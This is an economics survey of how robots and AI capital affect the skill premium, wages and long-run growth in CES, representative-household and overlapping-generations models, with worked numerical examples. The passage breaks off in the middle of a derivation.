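# Automation capital and the skill premium in long-run growth models

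## The skill premium, automation capital and overlapping generations

The skill premium is the wage of high-skilled workers divided by the wage of low-skilled workers. Economists usually measure it by comparing university graduates with people without a degree, so a premium of 2 means that graduates earn twice as much. It is a common measure of wage inequality and also affects whether a young person gains from studying.

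Over roughly the past fifteen years, growth theorists have asked how the skill premium changes when an economy builds up automation capital, meaning machines or software that do the work of people and that accumulate through investment. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*, separate automation capital from traditional capital, K, which needs workers to operate it. They divide automation capital into industrial robots, P, which mostly replace low-skilled workers, and AI capital, G, which mostly replaces high-skilled ones. The premium's long-run path depends on what the machines replace and on who saves the money to buy them, so the models need a theory of production and a theory of saving.

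In the United States, the premium fell in the 1940s, rebounded in the 1950s and 1960s, narrowed in the 1970s and rose sharply after 1980, according to Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*. Their log gaps of 0.40 in 1979 and 0.674 in 2017 mean that college-educated workers earned about 49 percent more than workers with a high-school education in 1979 and about 96 percent more in 2017. Most of that increase came before 2000. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, puts the premium at 39 percent in 1980, 79 percent in 2000 and slightly less than that in 2023. Levels differ between sources because samples and methods differ. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), estimate that the premium fell from 0.626 in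 2022 to 0.575 in 2026.

### How easily one kind of worker replaces another

Suppose an economy makes its output Y with low-skilled workers, Lᵤ, and high-skilled workers, Lₛ. Most of the models combine such inputs with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a·Lᵤ^γ + (1 − a)·Lₛ^γ]^(1/γ)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The exponent γ, which cannot exceed 1, determines how easily firms can substitute one kind of worker for the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − γ), is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. When γ = 1, the elasticity is infinite, and firms can swap one kind of worker for the other at a fixed rate. When γ = 0, it equals 1, which is the Cobb–Douglas case, where each input keeps a constant share of income. When γ is very negative, the elasticity is close to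 zero, and firms need the two kinds of worker in nearly fixed proportions. For example, Bloom and colleagues choose an exponent of 3/4 for low-skilled workers and robots, which gives an elasticity of 4, and an exponent of 1/3 for low-skill and high-skill tasks, which gives an elasticity of 1.5.

Firms in competitive markets pay each worker the output that one more worker of that kind would add. Dividing one wage by the other gives the skill premium:

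wₛ/wᵤ = [(1 − a)/a]·(Lₛ/Lᵤ)^(−1/σ)

With 100 low-skilled workers, 25 high-skilled workers, equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 2, the skill premium is (25/100)^(−1/2) = 2, which comes entirely from the scarcity of high-skilled workers. If their number doubles to 50, the premium falls by 29 percent to 1.41. The same doubling would lower the premium by 16 percent with an elasticity of 4 and by half with an elasticity of 1. The more easily firms can replace one group with the other, the less a change in numbers affects relative wages.

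### The race between education and technology

In logarithms, with a term for technology added, the relationship becomes the standard account of the premium:

ln(wₛ/wᵤ) = (1/σ)·[D − ln(Lₛ/Lᵤ)]

D is the relative demand for high-skilled workers, and ln(Lₛ/Lᵤ) is the log of their relative supply. In 1974 the economist Jan Tinbergen described demand and supply as runners in a race. Schooling raises relative supply, and each log point of increase lowers the log premium by 1/σ. Technology raises demand and pushes the premium back up. Autor and colleagues estimate σ at about 1.62 for the United States between 1914 and 2017, which means that 10 percent more relative supply lowers the premium by about 6 percent. On their figures, demand grew by 3.30 log points a year from 1979 to 2017 and supply by 2.13. The difference divided by 1.62 is 0.72 log points a year, which matches the actual rise in the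 premium. Between 1939 and 1979, supply grew slightly faster than demand and the premium fell a little.

Acemoglu and Autor (2023), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, multiply each group's labour by a productivity term, Aₛ or Aᵤ, and in their version D equals (σ − 1)·ln(Aₛ/Aᵤ). Making graduates more productive therefore raises their relative wage if σ is above 1 and lowers it if σ is below 1. When σ is below 1, firms need both groups in fairly rigid proportions, so the productivity gain leaves them with more graduate labour than they can use and too little non-graduate labour. In most studies, the estimate of σ for graduates and non-graduates is above 1.

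Economists can measure supply, but they can't observe the demand term D. They either approximate it with a smooth time trend or infer it from the premium, given a value of σ. The equation therefore fits the past well but offers little guidance about the next fifty years, because it includes no reason for demand to keep growing, slow down or reverse. Models with automation capital replace the trend with a stock of machines. Demand for skill then changes when people save and invest in robots or software, so the model must include their reasons for investing.

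### Three ways in which technology can favour the skilled

When the skill premium rises, low-skilled workers' pay can rise or fall, depending on the kind of technology causing the increase. The table below extends the example with 100 low-skilled and 25 high-skilled workers and an elasticity of 2. Wages are scaled so that the initial low-skilled wage is 100.

| Change in the economy | Low-skilled wage | High-skilled wage | Skill premium |
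|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Graduates double in number | 114 | 161 | 1.41 |
| Each graduate becomes twice as productive | 114 | 322 | 2.83 |
| Robots do the work of 100 more low-skilled workers | 90 | 255 | 2.83 |

A rise in graduates' productivity is an example of skill-biased technical change, the explanation that accompanies the usual form of the race equation. New technology raises the output of high-skilled workers by more than that of low-skilled workers. Inequality rises, but the low-skilled wage also rises, here by 14 percent, because low-skilled workers now work alongside more productive colleagues. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Tasks At Work* that in the standard models this kind of progress always raises the real wages of low-skilled workers.

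Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, observe that the real wages of unskilled American workers declined notably over four decades, which the standard model can produce only if technology gets worse. They also object that the model requires productivity to grow too fast. For graduates' productivity alone to explain the rise in the college premium between 1963 and 1987, it would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, would then have grown by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it actually grew by 1.2 percent.

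Capital–skill complementarity explains the skill premium by the equipment that firms buy. Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (1997), in *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*, assume that equipment replaces low-skilled workers more easily than high-skilled ones. As equipment gets cheaper, firms install more of it, and the productivity of graduates rises faster than that of other workers. Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, put the quality-adjusted American stock of equipment in 2019 at more than eighty times its 1963 level, while the stock of structures grew less than fivefold. They also find that the model still closely matches the skill premium in data up to 2019.

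Under this mechanism low-skilled wages can fall in absolute terms, but only under demanding conditions. In the production function that Ohanian and colleagues use, structures earn a fixed share α of output. Differentiating the low-skilled wage shows that extra equipment lowers it only if the elasticity of substitution between low-skilled labour and the bundle of equipment and graduates exceeds 1/α. If structures earn a tenth of output, the elasticity must exceed 10. At lower values, low-skilled wages still rise but fall behind graduate wages.

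Automation replaces one group of workers directly. In the last row of the table, the robots are perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers, so adding them has the same effect on wages as adding 100 low-skilled workers. The premium rises to 2.83, as it does when graduates become twice as productive, but here the low-skilled wage falls by 10 percent, a difference that an economist looking only at the premium would miss.

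The example leaves out traditional capital, which affects the level of wages. In the production function of Bloom and colleagues, more traditional capital (K) raises the wages of both groups in the same proportion, so the skill premium does not change. An economy that invests in factories as well as robots can therefore offset the wage loss of low-skilled workers without reducing the premium.

Acemoglu and Restrepo reach a related result with a model in which production consists of many tasks, each done by low-skilled workers, high-skilled workers or machines. Automation moves some tasks from low-skilled workers to machines, and the skill premium rises with the share of their tasks that these workers lose. High-skilled wages always rise, because the tasks that complement theirs become cheaper. Low-skilled wages may rise or fall, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks but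 cheaper production raises demand for everything else. If the machines cost only a little less than the workers they replace, demand rises little and low-skilled wages fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo also note that machines may take tasks from skilled workers, as they took spinning and weaving from artisans in the industrial revolution, and that the premium may then fall.

In the task account, the range of jobs that machines can do changes. In growth models with automation capital, machines can already do the job, and the number of machines changes depending on how much people save.

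### Who buys the machines

In 1965, Peter Diamond gave the overlapping-generations (OLG) model its standard form with production. People in the model live for two periods. They work when young and live on their savings in retirement when old, so at any moment a generation of workers coexists with a generation of capital owners.

A young person who earns w and saves s consumes w − s now and R·s in old age, where R is what one unit of saving pays back. With logarithmic utility the person maximises ln(w − s) + β·ln(R·s), where β is the weight on old age. At the best choice, a little more saving costs as much satisfaction now as it brings later, which means 1/(w − s) = β/s. Solving for s gives

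s = [β/(1 + β)]·w

The return R has dropped out, as QuantEcon's lecture *The Overlapping Generations Model* also points out for this form of utility. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also means people need to save less for a given retirement income. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel, so the young save a fixed share of their wages whatever the interest rate. If the weight on the future shrinks by 4 percent a year, β is about 0.29 over thirty years and the young save about 23 percent of their wages.

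These savings become the next period's capital. In the version set out in Reed College's *The Diamond Model*, the old own all the capital at the start of a period. The young buy it from them and may add new machines out of current output, while the old spend what they receive. With traditional capital, robots and two groups of workers, this gives

Kₜ₊₁ + Pₜ₊₁ = [β/(1 + β)]·(wᵤLᵤ + wₛLₛ)

with the wages and workers of period t on the right-hand side. How savers divide the total between K and P follows from a no-arbitrage condition: if robots paid more than factories, nobody would buy factories, so whenever savers hold both, both must earn the same return.

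The robots in the table raise output by 63 percent but total wages by only 3 percent, because the gains of the 25 graduates barely outweigh the losses of the 100 other workers. The rest of the new income goes to the robots' owners, who are old and consume it. The young save a fixed share of their wages, so their saving also grows by only 3 percent.

Many growth models instead assume a representative household, a single family that lives for ever and saves from both wages and capital income. In the same example this household has 63 percent more income to save from. It also keeps postponing consumption for as long as the return on capital more than makes up for its impatience. Gasteiger and Prettner (2021), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, show that automation can sustain growth for ever without technological progress in a model with a representative household,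 but not in one with overlapping generations, where automation holds down the wages that pay for investment.

Neither assumption describes real savers very well. Groth (2017), in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics*, lists other motives for saving, including bequests to heirs and the prestige and power that come with wealth, and notes that Diamond's model includes only saving for retirement. Results that depend on the old spending all their capital income are less convincing for a country where a few wealthy families own most of the machines and pass them on. For most households, which own little beyond a pension and perhaps a home, the OLG rule is probably more accurate than the assumption of an infinitely lived family.

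### How long the long run is

One period in an overlapping generations (OLG) model is the length of a generation, roughly 25 to 30 years. The economy may take four periods, or 100 to 120 years, to reach a steady state, when variables per person stop changing. The rise in the American skill premium from 1979 to 2017 would fit into little more than one period. Long-run results can therefore concern people whose parents are not yet born. The first period after a change covers most of the working life of people who are young when it happens, so if low-skilled wages fall for one period and then recover, young low-skilled workers spend most of their careers on lower pay.

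The long period also means that a worker earns a single wage for a whole career, so the model cannot represent someone who loses a job to a machine at forty and retrains. Wage growth of 1 percent a year compounds to 35 percent over thirty years, so small annual differences become large within one period. The fall in the premium between 2022 and 2026 lasted less than a sixth of a period, which is too short to confirm or refute a model of this kind.

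## Robots that replace low-skilled workers

The first growth models with robots had only one kind of worker. In 2011 the economist Erling Steigum added robots to a model with a representative household. Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, added them to the Solow model, in which people save a fixed share of output. Both models keep traditional capital separate from robots. Without technological progress, output in Prettner's version is

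Y = K^α·(L + P)^(1−α)

L is the number of workers, P is the number of robots, each doing the work of one person, and α is the share of output that traditional capital earns. Because the function adds P to L, firms can replace workers with robots one for one, however many robots they already have. Steigum's function also covers cases where workers and robots are imperfect substitutes.

### Why growth does not run out

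In the ordinary Solow model, saving alone cannot sustain growth. As each worker gets more machines, each extra machine adds less output, until all saving goes into replacing worn-out equipment. Robots remove this limit because they supply the labour that traditional capital needs.

The no-arbitrage condition shows how. A unit of traditional capital earns αY/K. A robot earns (1 − α)Y/(L + P), which is also the wage, since a robot and a worker do the same job. At first traditional capital is scarce and earns more, so savers buy no robots. With α at 1/3, they buy the first one when traditional capital reaches half a unit per worker. From then on the two returns must be equal:

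α/K = (1 − α)/(L + P)

This means that K makes up the fraction α of the sum K + P + L, and that robots and workers together make up the rest. Putting these fractions into the production function gives

Y = B·(K + P + L), with B = α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)

Output is now proportional to total capital plus a fixed contribution from workers. This is AK production, in which the return on investment doesn't fall as capital grows. With α at 1/3, B is about 0.53, so each further unit of saving adds about 0.53 units of output. If people save a share s of output, capital wears out at rate δ and the population grows at rate n, output per person eventually grows at the rate s·B − δ − n. Saving 20 percent, with 5 percent depreciation and 1 percent population growth, gives growth of about 4.6 percent a year without any technological progress. Faster population growth lowers this rate because the same savings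 are spread across more people.

The wage also equals B, so it stays constant while output grows. Workers' share of income, (1 − α)·L/(L + P), therefore shrinks towards zero. Lankisch (2017), in *Effekte der Automatisierung auf Wirtschaftswachstum und Lohnentwicklung*, a thesis that compares several of these models, finds that growth rises with the efficiency of robots. But more efficient robots lower the wage, which must match the cost of having a robot do one person's work. If one unit of robot capital does the work of two people instead of one, and α is 1/3, the return on capital rises by 59 percent and the wage falls by 21 percent.

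Prettner's model puts a fixed fraction of savings into traditional capital and the rest into robots, regardless of their returns, and so does not use the no-arbitrage condition. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, object that traditional capital and robots are equally good ways to store wealth and must therefore earn the same return. In their view this flaw invalidates Prettner's main findings. The corrected model still produces perpetual growth, however, as the derivation above shows. Equal returns lead savers to put a fraction α of savings into traditional capital, which is the split that maximises growth in Prettner's formula. His estimate that automation explains about 14 percent of the decline in the American labour share is harder to defend. Heer and Irmen calculate that the model greatly overstates the decline over the past fifty years.

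### Adding high-skilled workers

Lankisch, Prettner and Prskawetz (2019), in *How can robots affect wage inequality?*, extend the model to two groups of workers. Robots are perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers but only imperfect substitutes for high-skilled ones. The production function, which Bloom and colleagues restate, is

Y = K^α·[(1 − β)·Lₛ^γ + β·(P + Lᵤ)^γ]^((1−α)/γ)

β is the weight on low-skilled work, and γ again determines how easily it can replace high-skilled work. Differentiating Y with respect to Lₛ and Lᵤ gives two wages with most of their terms, including traditional capital, in common. These terms cancel in the ratio, which leaves

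wₛ/wᵤ = [(1 − β)/β]·[(P + Lᵤ)/Lₛ]^(1−γ)

This is the supply-and-demand formula for the skill premium, with robots counted as low-skilled workers. If γ is 1/3, the elasticity of substitution is 1.5, and doubling P + Lᵤ multiplies the premium by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59.

With 100 low-skilled workers, 25 high-skilled workers, equal weights, and α and γ both at 1/3, the skill premium starts at 2.52. Adding 100 robots while holding traditional capital fixed raises the premium to 4.00. High-skilled wages rise 16 percent and low-skilled wages fall 27 percent. Traditional capital would have to grow to about 2.6 times its original level to restore the original low-skilled wage.

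High-skilled workers do not always gain from these robots. The robots make high-skilled labour scarcer relative to low-skilled work, which raises high-skilled wages. They also increase the amount of work done with the same factories and buildings, which puts downward pressure on all wages. Bloom and colleagues show that the first effect is larger if γ < 1 − α. With α at 1/3, γ must be below 2/3, so the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work must be below 3. If the elasticity were 4, the 100 robots would lower high-skilled wages by about 4 percent. The skill premium would still rise by 19 percent because low-skilled wages would fall further.

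The condition applies only while traditional capital is fixed. Once savers can buy both kinds of capital, the low-skilled wage equals the return on capital, since both equal the return on a robot. Competition leaves firms no profit, so all output goes to capital, low-skilled workers and high-skilled workers. If accumulation pushes down the return on capital, and with it the low-skilled wage, the high-skilled wage must rise. This holds for any γ below 1, so once traditional capital has had time to adjust, high-skilled workers gain even if they are easy to replace with low-skilled ones.

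### Three possible long runs

Continued growth depends on whether the return on capital has a floor. In the table below, α is 1/3 and β is 1/2. The table starts when savers buy their first robot, with four low-skilled workers for every high-skilled one. It shows the low-skilled wage, which is also the return on capital, as an index starting at 100. The number in brackets is the factor by which the skill premium has risen.

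| γ (elasticity) | P + Lᵤ doubles | P + Lᵤ grows sixteenfold | P + Lᵤ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (1.5) | 90 (1.6) | 70 (6.3) | 52 (no limit) |
| 0 (1) | 79 (2) | 40 (16) | 0 (no limit) |
| −1 (0.5) | 46 (4) | 3 (256) | 0 (no limit) |

When γ is above zero, production can eventually continue without high-skilled workers. Extra robots still add output even when there are very few high-skilled workers per robot, and the return on capital settles at α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)·β^((1−α)/γ). If the savings from this return more than cover depreciation and population growth, the economy grows forever. The low-skilled wage falls to its floor, here about half of its starting level, and stays there, while the skill premium keeps rising. If output per person grows by 2 percent a year in this phase and γ is 1/3, the premium grows by about 1.3 percent a year, or by nearly half over thirty years.

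High-skilled wages grow without limit in this case, but more slowly than output, so even high-skilled workers' share of income tends to zero. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, show that labour's total share of income also tends to zero under more general conditions, so the result does not depend on the CES function. They start from the fact that people can accumulate claims on physical capital without limit, whereas skills remain tied to individual workers. They also assume that automation is technically possible across sectors, that robots can help produce robot services, that demand does not shift towards labour as people get richer, and that people are sufficiently patient.

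When γ is zero, the economy always needs some high-skilled labour, and each round of investment earns less than the last. In the example, doubling both kinds of capital eventually raises output by only 59 percent. In the end, saving is only enough to replace worn-out capital and equip new workers, so output per person stops growing. The premium stops rising too, because the number of robots per worker stops growing. The economy therefore never approaches the unlimited values in the last two rows of the table.

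A negative γ makes high-skilled labour a bottleneck. For example, when γ is −1, the weights are equal and traditional capital is fixed, 25 high-skilled workers combined with any number of low-skilled workers and robots cannot contribute more than 50 workers in each group would.

 Extra robots soon add almost nothing, the return collapses, and savers stop adding to their capital much earlier than in the other cases.

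The usual estimates of the elasticity are above 1, which implies a positive γ and favours the case with endless growth. Lankisch also finds that the two-skill model with a fixed saving rate can grow without technological progress. But the estimates come from economies in which the ratio of low-skilled to high-skilled work varied only modestly, so they provide little evidence about an economy with sixty robots for every graduate.

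### The American record since the 1970s

Lankisch, Prettner and Prskawetz set out to explain three developments together: rising output per person, falling real wages for low-skilled workers and a rising premium for higher education. They find their model consistent with American data since the 1970s. The falling wages are the most informative of the three, because the standard race model does not readily explain them.

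The model is harder to reconcile with the size of the growth in demand for graduates. Its demand term in the race equation is ln(1 + P/Lᵤ) plus a constant. Autor and colleagues estimate that relative demand for graduates grew by a factor of 3.5 from 1979 to 2017. If automation caused all of this growth, starting from no robots, then by 2017 robots were doing 2.5 times as much work as all low-skilled workers. Bloom and colleagues count 98.3 million American workers without a degree in 2019 and value the stock of industrial robots at $17.3 billion. *The Skill Premium Across Countries in the Era of Industrial Robots* (Ribeiro and Prettner, 2025) uses a price of $52,810 per robot. At that price, the stock is about 330,000 robots, and each would have to do the work of roughly 750 people.

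Industrial robots alone therefore cannot be the P of the model. In a thesis, Lankisch uses "robots" to mean every kind of capital that replaces labour, including software, and admits that the line between these and ordinary machines is often blurred. This wider definition makes the required quantity more plausible, but nobody has counted such capital in units of workers replaced. The model therefore matches the American record only in direction.

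Lankisch, Prettner and Prskawetz conclude that investment in higher education can soften the negative effects of automation. In the example with 100 robots, training 20 of the 100 low-skilled workers brings the premium back from 4.00 to 2.52. The remaining low-skilled workers still earn 18 percent less than before the robots came, compared with 27 percent less without the training, and their wages recover fully only if traditional capital grows by 80 percent. Each additional 100 robots requires training another 20 workers, so no low-skilled workers are left at 500 robots. In this model, education can therefore hold back the premium for a few decades, but not indefinitely if the number of robots keeps growing.

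### If robots are only close substitutes

The flat low-skilled wage depends on robots being perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers. The later model of Bloom and colleagues instead combines the two in a separate CES function with an exponent θ below 1. Ribeiro and Prettner show that robots then raise the skill premium if and only if θ > γ, meaning that robots replace low-skilled workers more easily than low-skilled work replaces high-skilled work. The condition holds with their values of θ = 3/4 and γ = 1/3.

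The result for wage levels changes much more. Low-skilled workers are no longer identical to robots, and they become relatively scarcer as robots multiply. The ratio of the low-skilled wage to a robot's earnings rises with (P/Lᵤ)^(1−θ). As long as γ is positive, the return on robots still settles at a floor, so low-skilled wages eventually grow without limit. With θ at 3/4, each doubling of the robot stock raises the low-skilled wage by about 19 percent in the long run and the skill premium by about 33 percent, so both groups get richer but inequality still widens. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* makes a similar point for an economy with one kind of labour, where wages can rise with capital if capital and labour are close but imperfect substitutes, even if capital can produce everything without people.

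When there are few robots, an elasticity of substitution of 4 between robots and low-skilled workers is hard to tell apart from an infinite one, but the two have opposite long-run effects on low-skilled pay. Perfect substitution is therefore a reasonable approximation for the first decades of automation but risky for the distant future.

Task-based models also differ in their predictions about wage levels. *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model* (Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura, 2023) assumes that either workers or ordinary capital can perform each task. As capital accumulates, firms automate more tasks until the cost of doing a task by hand equals the cost of doing it by machine. Output becomes linear in capital and the wage stays constant, although the model has no separate stock of robots. The assumption that firms can automate every task has the same role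 as perfect substitution in the robot models.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, the productivity gain from automation outweighs the displacement of workers in the long run, because capital adjusts until the interest rate returns to its original level. In the model of Lankisch, Prettner and Prskawetz, by contrast, a constant interest rate fixes the low-skilled wage, because a robot is always available to do the same job at that cost. The results differ depending on whether low-skilled workers keep some tasks that machines cannot do as cheaply.

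### More than two groups, and people who change group

Dividing the workforce into two groups also hides losses among middle-skilled workers. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) instead model skills and task complexity as continuous ranges. Machines may take over tasks of intermediate complexity first if low-skilled workers are cheap and capital is expensive to use in the simplest tasks. More productive capital then polarises employment and wages, and the skill premium can move in both directions as automation advances. A minimum wage makes this pattern less likely because it increases the incentive to automate the simplest tasks.

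A column on VoxEU reports that robots were especially good substitutes for production workers, and that their spread lowered relative wages in the middle of the occupational wage distribution. The ratio of 90th-percentile to median wages rose by 6.4 percent. In a two-group model, part of this change would appear as a rising skill premium, but the lowest-paid workers would wrongly appear among the main losers.

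The model also fixes the size of each group. Sasaki, Shimizu and Ishihara (2025), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and Wage Inequality*, examine a related growth model in which the skilled share of the workforce can change. After correcting an earlier definition of the model's balanced growth path, they find that this share tends to one while the premium rises without limit. Almost everyone ends up in the better-paid group, so the enormous premium affects very few people, and inequality across the whole population need not rise without limit. As the skilled share approaches one, output per person grows at the rate in Charles Jones's 1995 model of research instead of the AK rate.

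### Where the savings come from

When γ is above zero and people save a fixed share of their income, a larger share makes the skill premium rise faster but doesn't change the lower bound on the low-skilled wage. In Steigum's model, the household instead chooses how much to save. In both versions, income from robots helps pay for more robots.

In a model where technological change makes wages grow over time, Acemoglu finds that a higher saving rate leads firms to automate more, which first lowers the wage and later slows its growth.

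Whether robots can sustain growth depends on the source of savings as well as the savings rate. Lankisch's thesis also includes an overlapping-generations model with the same two groups of workers and the same robots. In this model, robots still raise the skill premium and lower low-skilled pay, but they cannot sustain growth, consistent with Gasteiger and Prettner's result.

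## Generations that save only from their wages

Robots can lower wages, and in an overlapping-generations economy wages pay for the next generation's capital. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, built a small model of this effect. Everyone starts out low-skilled. Young people work, consume part of their wages and spend the rest on machines and training. In old age they live on what their machines and skills earn. The high-skilled workers are therefore old people who trained when young, so the skill premium is a wage gap between generations.

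### A premium between young and old

In their numerical example, output is

Y = 10·(Lᵤ + u·P)^a·Lₛ^(1−a)

Lₛ is the amount of skill that older workers have acquired, and u is the number of low-skilled workers that one machine replaces. Sachs and Kotlikoff report a = 0.5, but their results fit a = 0.6. The young save half their wages, and both machines and skills last for one period.

One unit of saving buys either one machine or one unit of skill. The machine will earn u times the low-skilled wage, and the skill will earn the high-skilled wage. Savers buy both only if both earn the same, so the skill premium must equal u.

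Sachs and Kotlikoff then let u rise from 1 to 10 without warning. The table shows their results, with the premium calculated from them.

| | Before | Machines improve | One generation later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled wage | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Skill premium | 1.0 | 5.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |
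| Lifetime utility of the young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Output nearly triples at first, and the gains go to the old, who own the machines and the skills. Their lifetime utility is 11.22, about twice that of their parents. The young earn half as much as the previous generation did and so save half as much. In the long run the economy has half as many machines as before and less than a third as much skill. Output is still a quarter above its original level, but every generation born after the initial old is worse off. Lifetime utility falls from 5.76 to 4.58. Because utility is the geometric mean of consumption in youth and old age, this is equivalent to losing a fifth of consumption in both periods. Actual consumption falls 60 percent in youth and rises 59 percent in old age.

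Sachs and Kotlikoff describe a downward spiral in which lower wages reduce saving, which reduces wages again. In their example the spiral ends quickly because, once savers can choose their mix of machines and skills, the no-arbitrage condition fixes the wage at 2.03 however much they save. The second drop in the wage, from 2.53 to 2.03, happens because savers switch from skills to machines. If they foresee the improvement, they switch in advance and the wage falls to 2.03 immediately. Low saving mainly reduces output. With foresight, output falls from 53.84 to 22.66 in one generation, although neither the technology nor the wage changes.

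The low-skilled wage must fall in this example because machines are perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers. Sachs and Kotlikoff also derive a condition for imperfect substitutes, holding the stocks of machines and skills fixed. Better machines lower the low-skilled wage if

elasticity between machines and low-skilled workers > (elasticity between low-skill and high-skill work) / (high-skilled workers' share of income)

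With the elasticities of 4 and 1.5 that Bloom and colleagues use, the wage falls if high-skilled workers receive more than 37.5 percent of income. Even then, the young may not be worse off over their lifetimes, because their savings earn a higher return. They are more likely to be worse off if they care little about old age.

American incomes by age offer some support for the idea of a gap between generations. Sachs and Kotlikoff report that the median income of men aged 45 to 54 was 4 percent higher than that of men aged 25 to 34 in 1950, 11 percent higher in 1970 and 41 percent higher in 2011. Among women, the gap narrowed from 15 percent in 1970 to 11 percent in 2011, perhaps because machines replaced more men than women in manufacturing. They also attribute part of the decline in low-skilled wages to competition from workers abroad. The evidence is loose because many young workers have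 degrees and many older ones do not, so a gap between age groups is not the same as the skill premium that economists usually measure.

### Better robots and poorer generations

Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018), in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, leave out skills and ask when better robots make later generations worse off, an outcome called immiserization. In their model, two kinds of firm make the same product. Traditional firms combine capital K and labor L to produce K^α·L^(1−α). Robot firms need no workers, and each unit of robot capital produces Θ units of output.

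Because savers can always buy robots and earn Θ, traditional capital must earn Θ too. When robots improve, savers move money out of factories until the remaining ones are scarce enough to match the new return. Workers then have less equipment, and their wage falls to

w = (1 − α)·(α/Θ)^(α/(1−α))

With α at 1/3, doubling Θ reduces traditional capital per worker by 65 percent and the wage by 29 percent.

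Each generation loses from the lower wage in youth and gains from the higher return in old age. If people save a share s of their wages, a permanent rise in Θ changes their lifetime utility in proportion to

s − α/(1 − α)

Later generations therefore lose if the share of wages people save, s, is smaller than α/(1 − α), which is one half when α is 1/3. Only people already working when the news arrives are certain to gain, because they have earned the old wage and will receive the new return.

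Suppose people save 30 percent of their wages and Θ rises from 2 to 4. The lucky generation gains the equivalent of 23 percent more consumption in both periods of life, while every later generation loses the equivalent of 13 percent.

Saving less than this threshold is not unusual. Without robots, each unit of capital would return α/((1 − α)s). Later generations lose whenever this return is greater than 1, meaning that savers get back more than they put in. Savers also start buying robots only when Θ exceeds this return. Most economies in which people invest voluntarily would probably meet the condition for immiserization, if the rest of the model described them well.

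### Transfers that leave every generation better off

Better machines let the economy produce more from the same inputs, so a government can in principle compensate everyone who loses. Sachs and Kotlikoff suggest a one-time levy on the generation that receives the windfall. When machines improve, the government takes about a fifth of them from the old. It keeps these machines invested, uses part of their earnings to replace them as they wear out, and pays the rest to each new generation of young workers. The taxed generation still has a lifetime utility of 10.48, well above the original 5.76. Later generations reach about 16, because the payments add to their saving as well as their consumption. The gains are so large partly because machines in the example become ten times as productive.

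Sachs and colleagues propose a permanent tax on retirees' capital income instead. The government sets the tax to raise exactly enough to give the young back their lost wages. Their income and saving then stay the same, while each unit of saving produces more. In the example where Θ rises from 2 to 4, retirees have 51 percent more to spend after paying the tax. Every generation gains the equivalent of 13 percent more consumption in both periods, instead of every later generation losing 13 percent.

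The tax may have to be high. In a two-sector simulation in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda 2015), the rate is about 70 percent of capital income. With logarithmic utility, even a tax this high does not discourage saving. If real savers save less when returns fall, the transfers will cost more than these calculations suggest.

In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues find that redistribution can prevent immiserization if governments tailor it to skill groups and generations, but that blunt measures, such as forcing companies to make their technology open source, can make matters worse.

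### Why growth stops

Gasteiger and Prettner combine the same saving behaviour with the production function from Prettner's earlier model, which has a single group of workers. Adding a productivity factor A, which they set to 1, gives

Y = A·K^α·(L + P)^(1−α)

If savers hold both kinds of capital, the no-arbitrage condition from the previous section gives the number of robots:

P = [(1 − α)/α]·K − L

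Putting this into the production function removes both L and P:

Y = A·[(1 − α)/α]^(1−α)·K

Output is proportional to traditional capital, so this economy has the same AK production that allows endless growth under a representative household. The no-arbitrage condition also fixes the wage:

w = A·B, with B = α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)

The last step is asset accumulation. Next period's capital comes only from the share s of their wages that the young save, since all existing capital wears out within a generation. If the population grows at rate n per generation, capital per worker in the next period is

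kₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₁ = s·A·B/(1 + n)

where k and p are traditional capital and robots per worker. Using the no-arbitrage condition again gives

kₜ₊₁ = α·[1 + s·A·B/(1 + n)]

The right-hand side contains only constants, so the next generation will own the same amount of capital per worker however much the economy has today. If the old received twice as many machines of both kinds, output would rise, but wages would be the same as before once the no-arbitrage condition held. The young would save no more than their parents did, and the additional machines would not be replaced when they wore out. The economy reaches its steady state as soon as savers hold both kinds of capital and have had one period to invest.

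Gasteiger and Prettner show that technological progress can still make this economy grow. If workers become more productive at a constant rate, output per person grows at that rate in the long run. Automation does not add to this growth, whereas it would be a second source of growth in a model with a representative household.

### When savers build robots, and what they lose by it

As in the previous section, savers buy robots only once traditional capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α). Without robots, it would settle at

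k = [s·(1 − α)·A/(1 + n)]^(1/(1−α))

This amount is large enough to make robots worthwhile if

A > α·(1 + n)/[(1 − α)·s·B]

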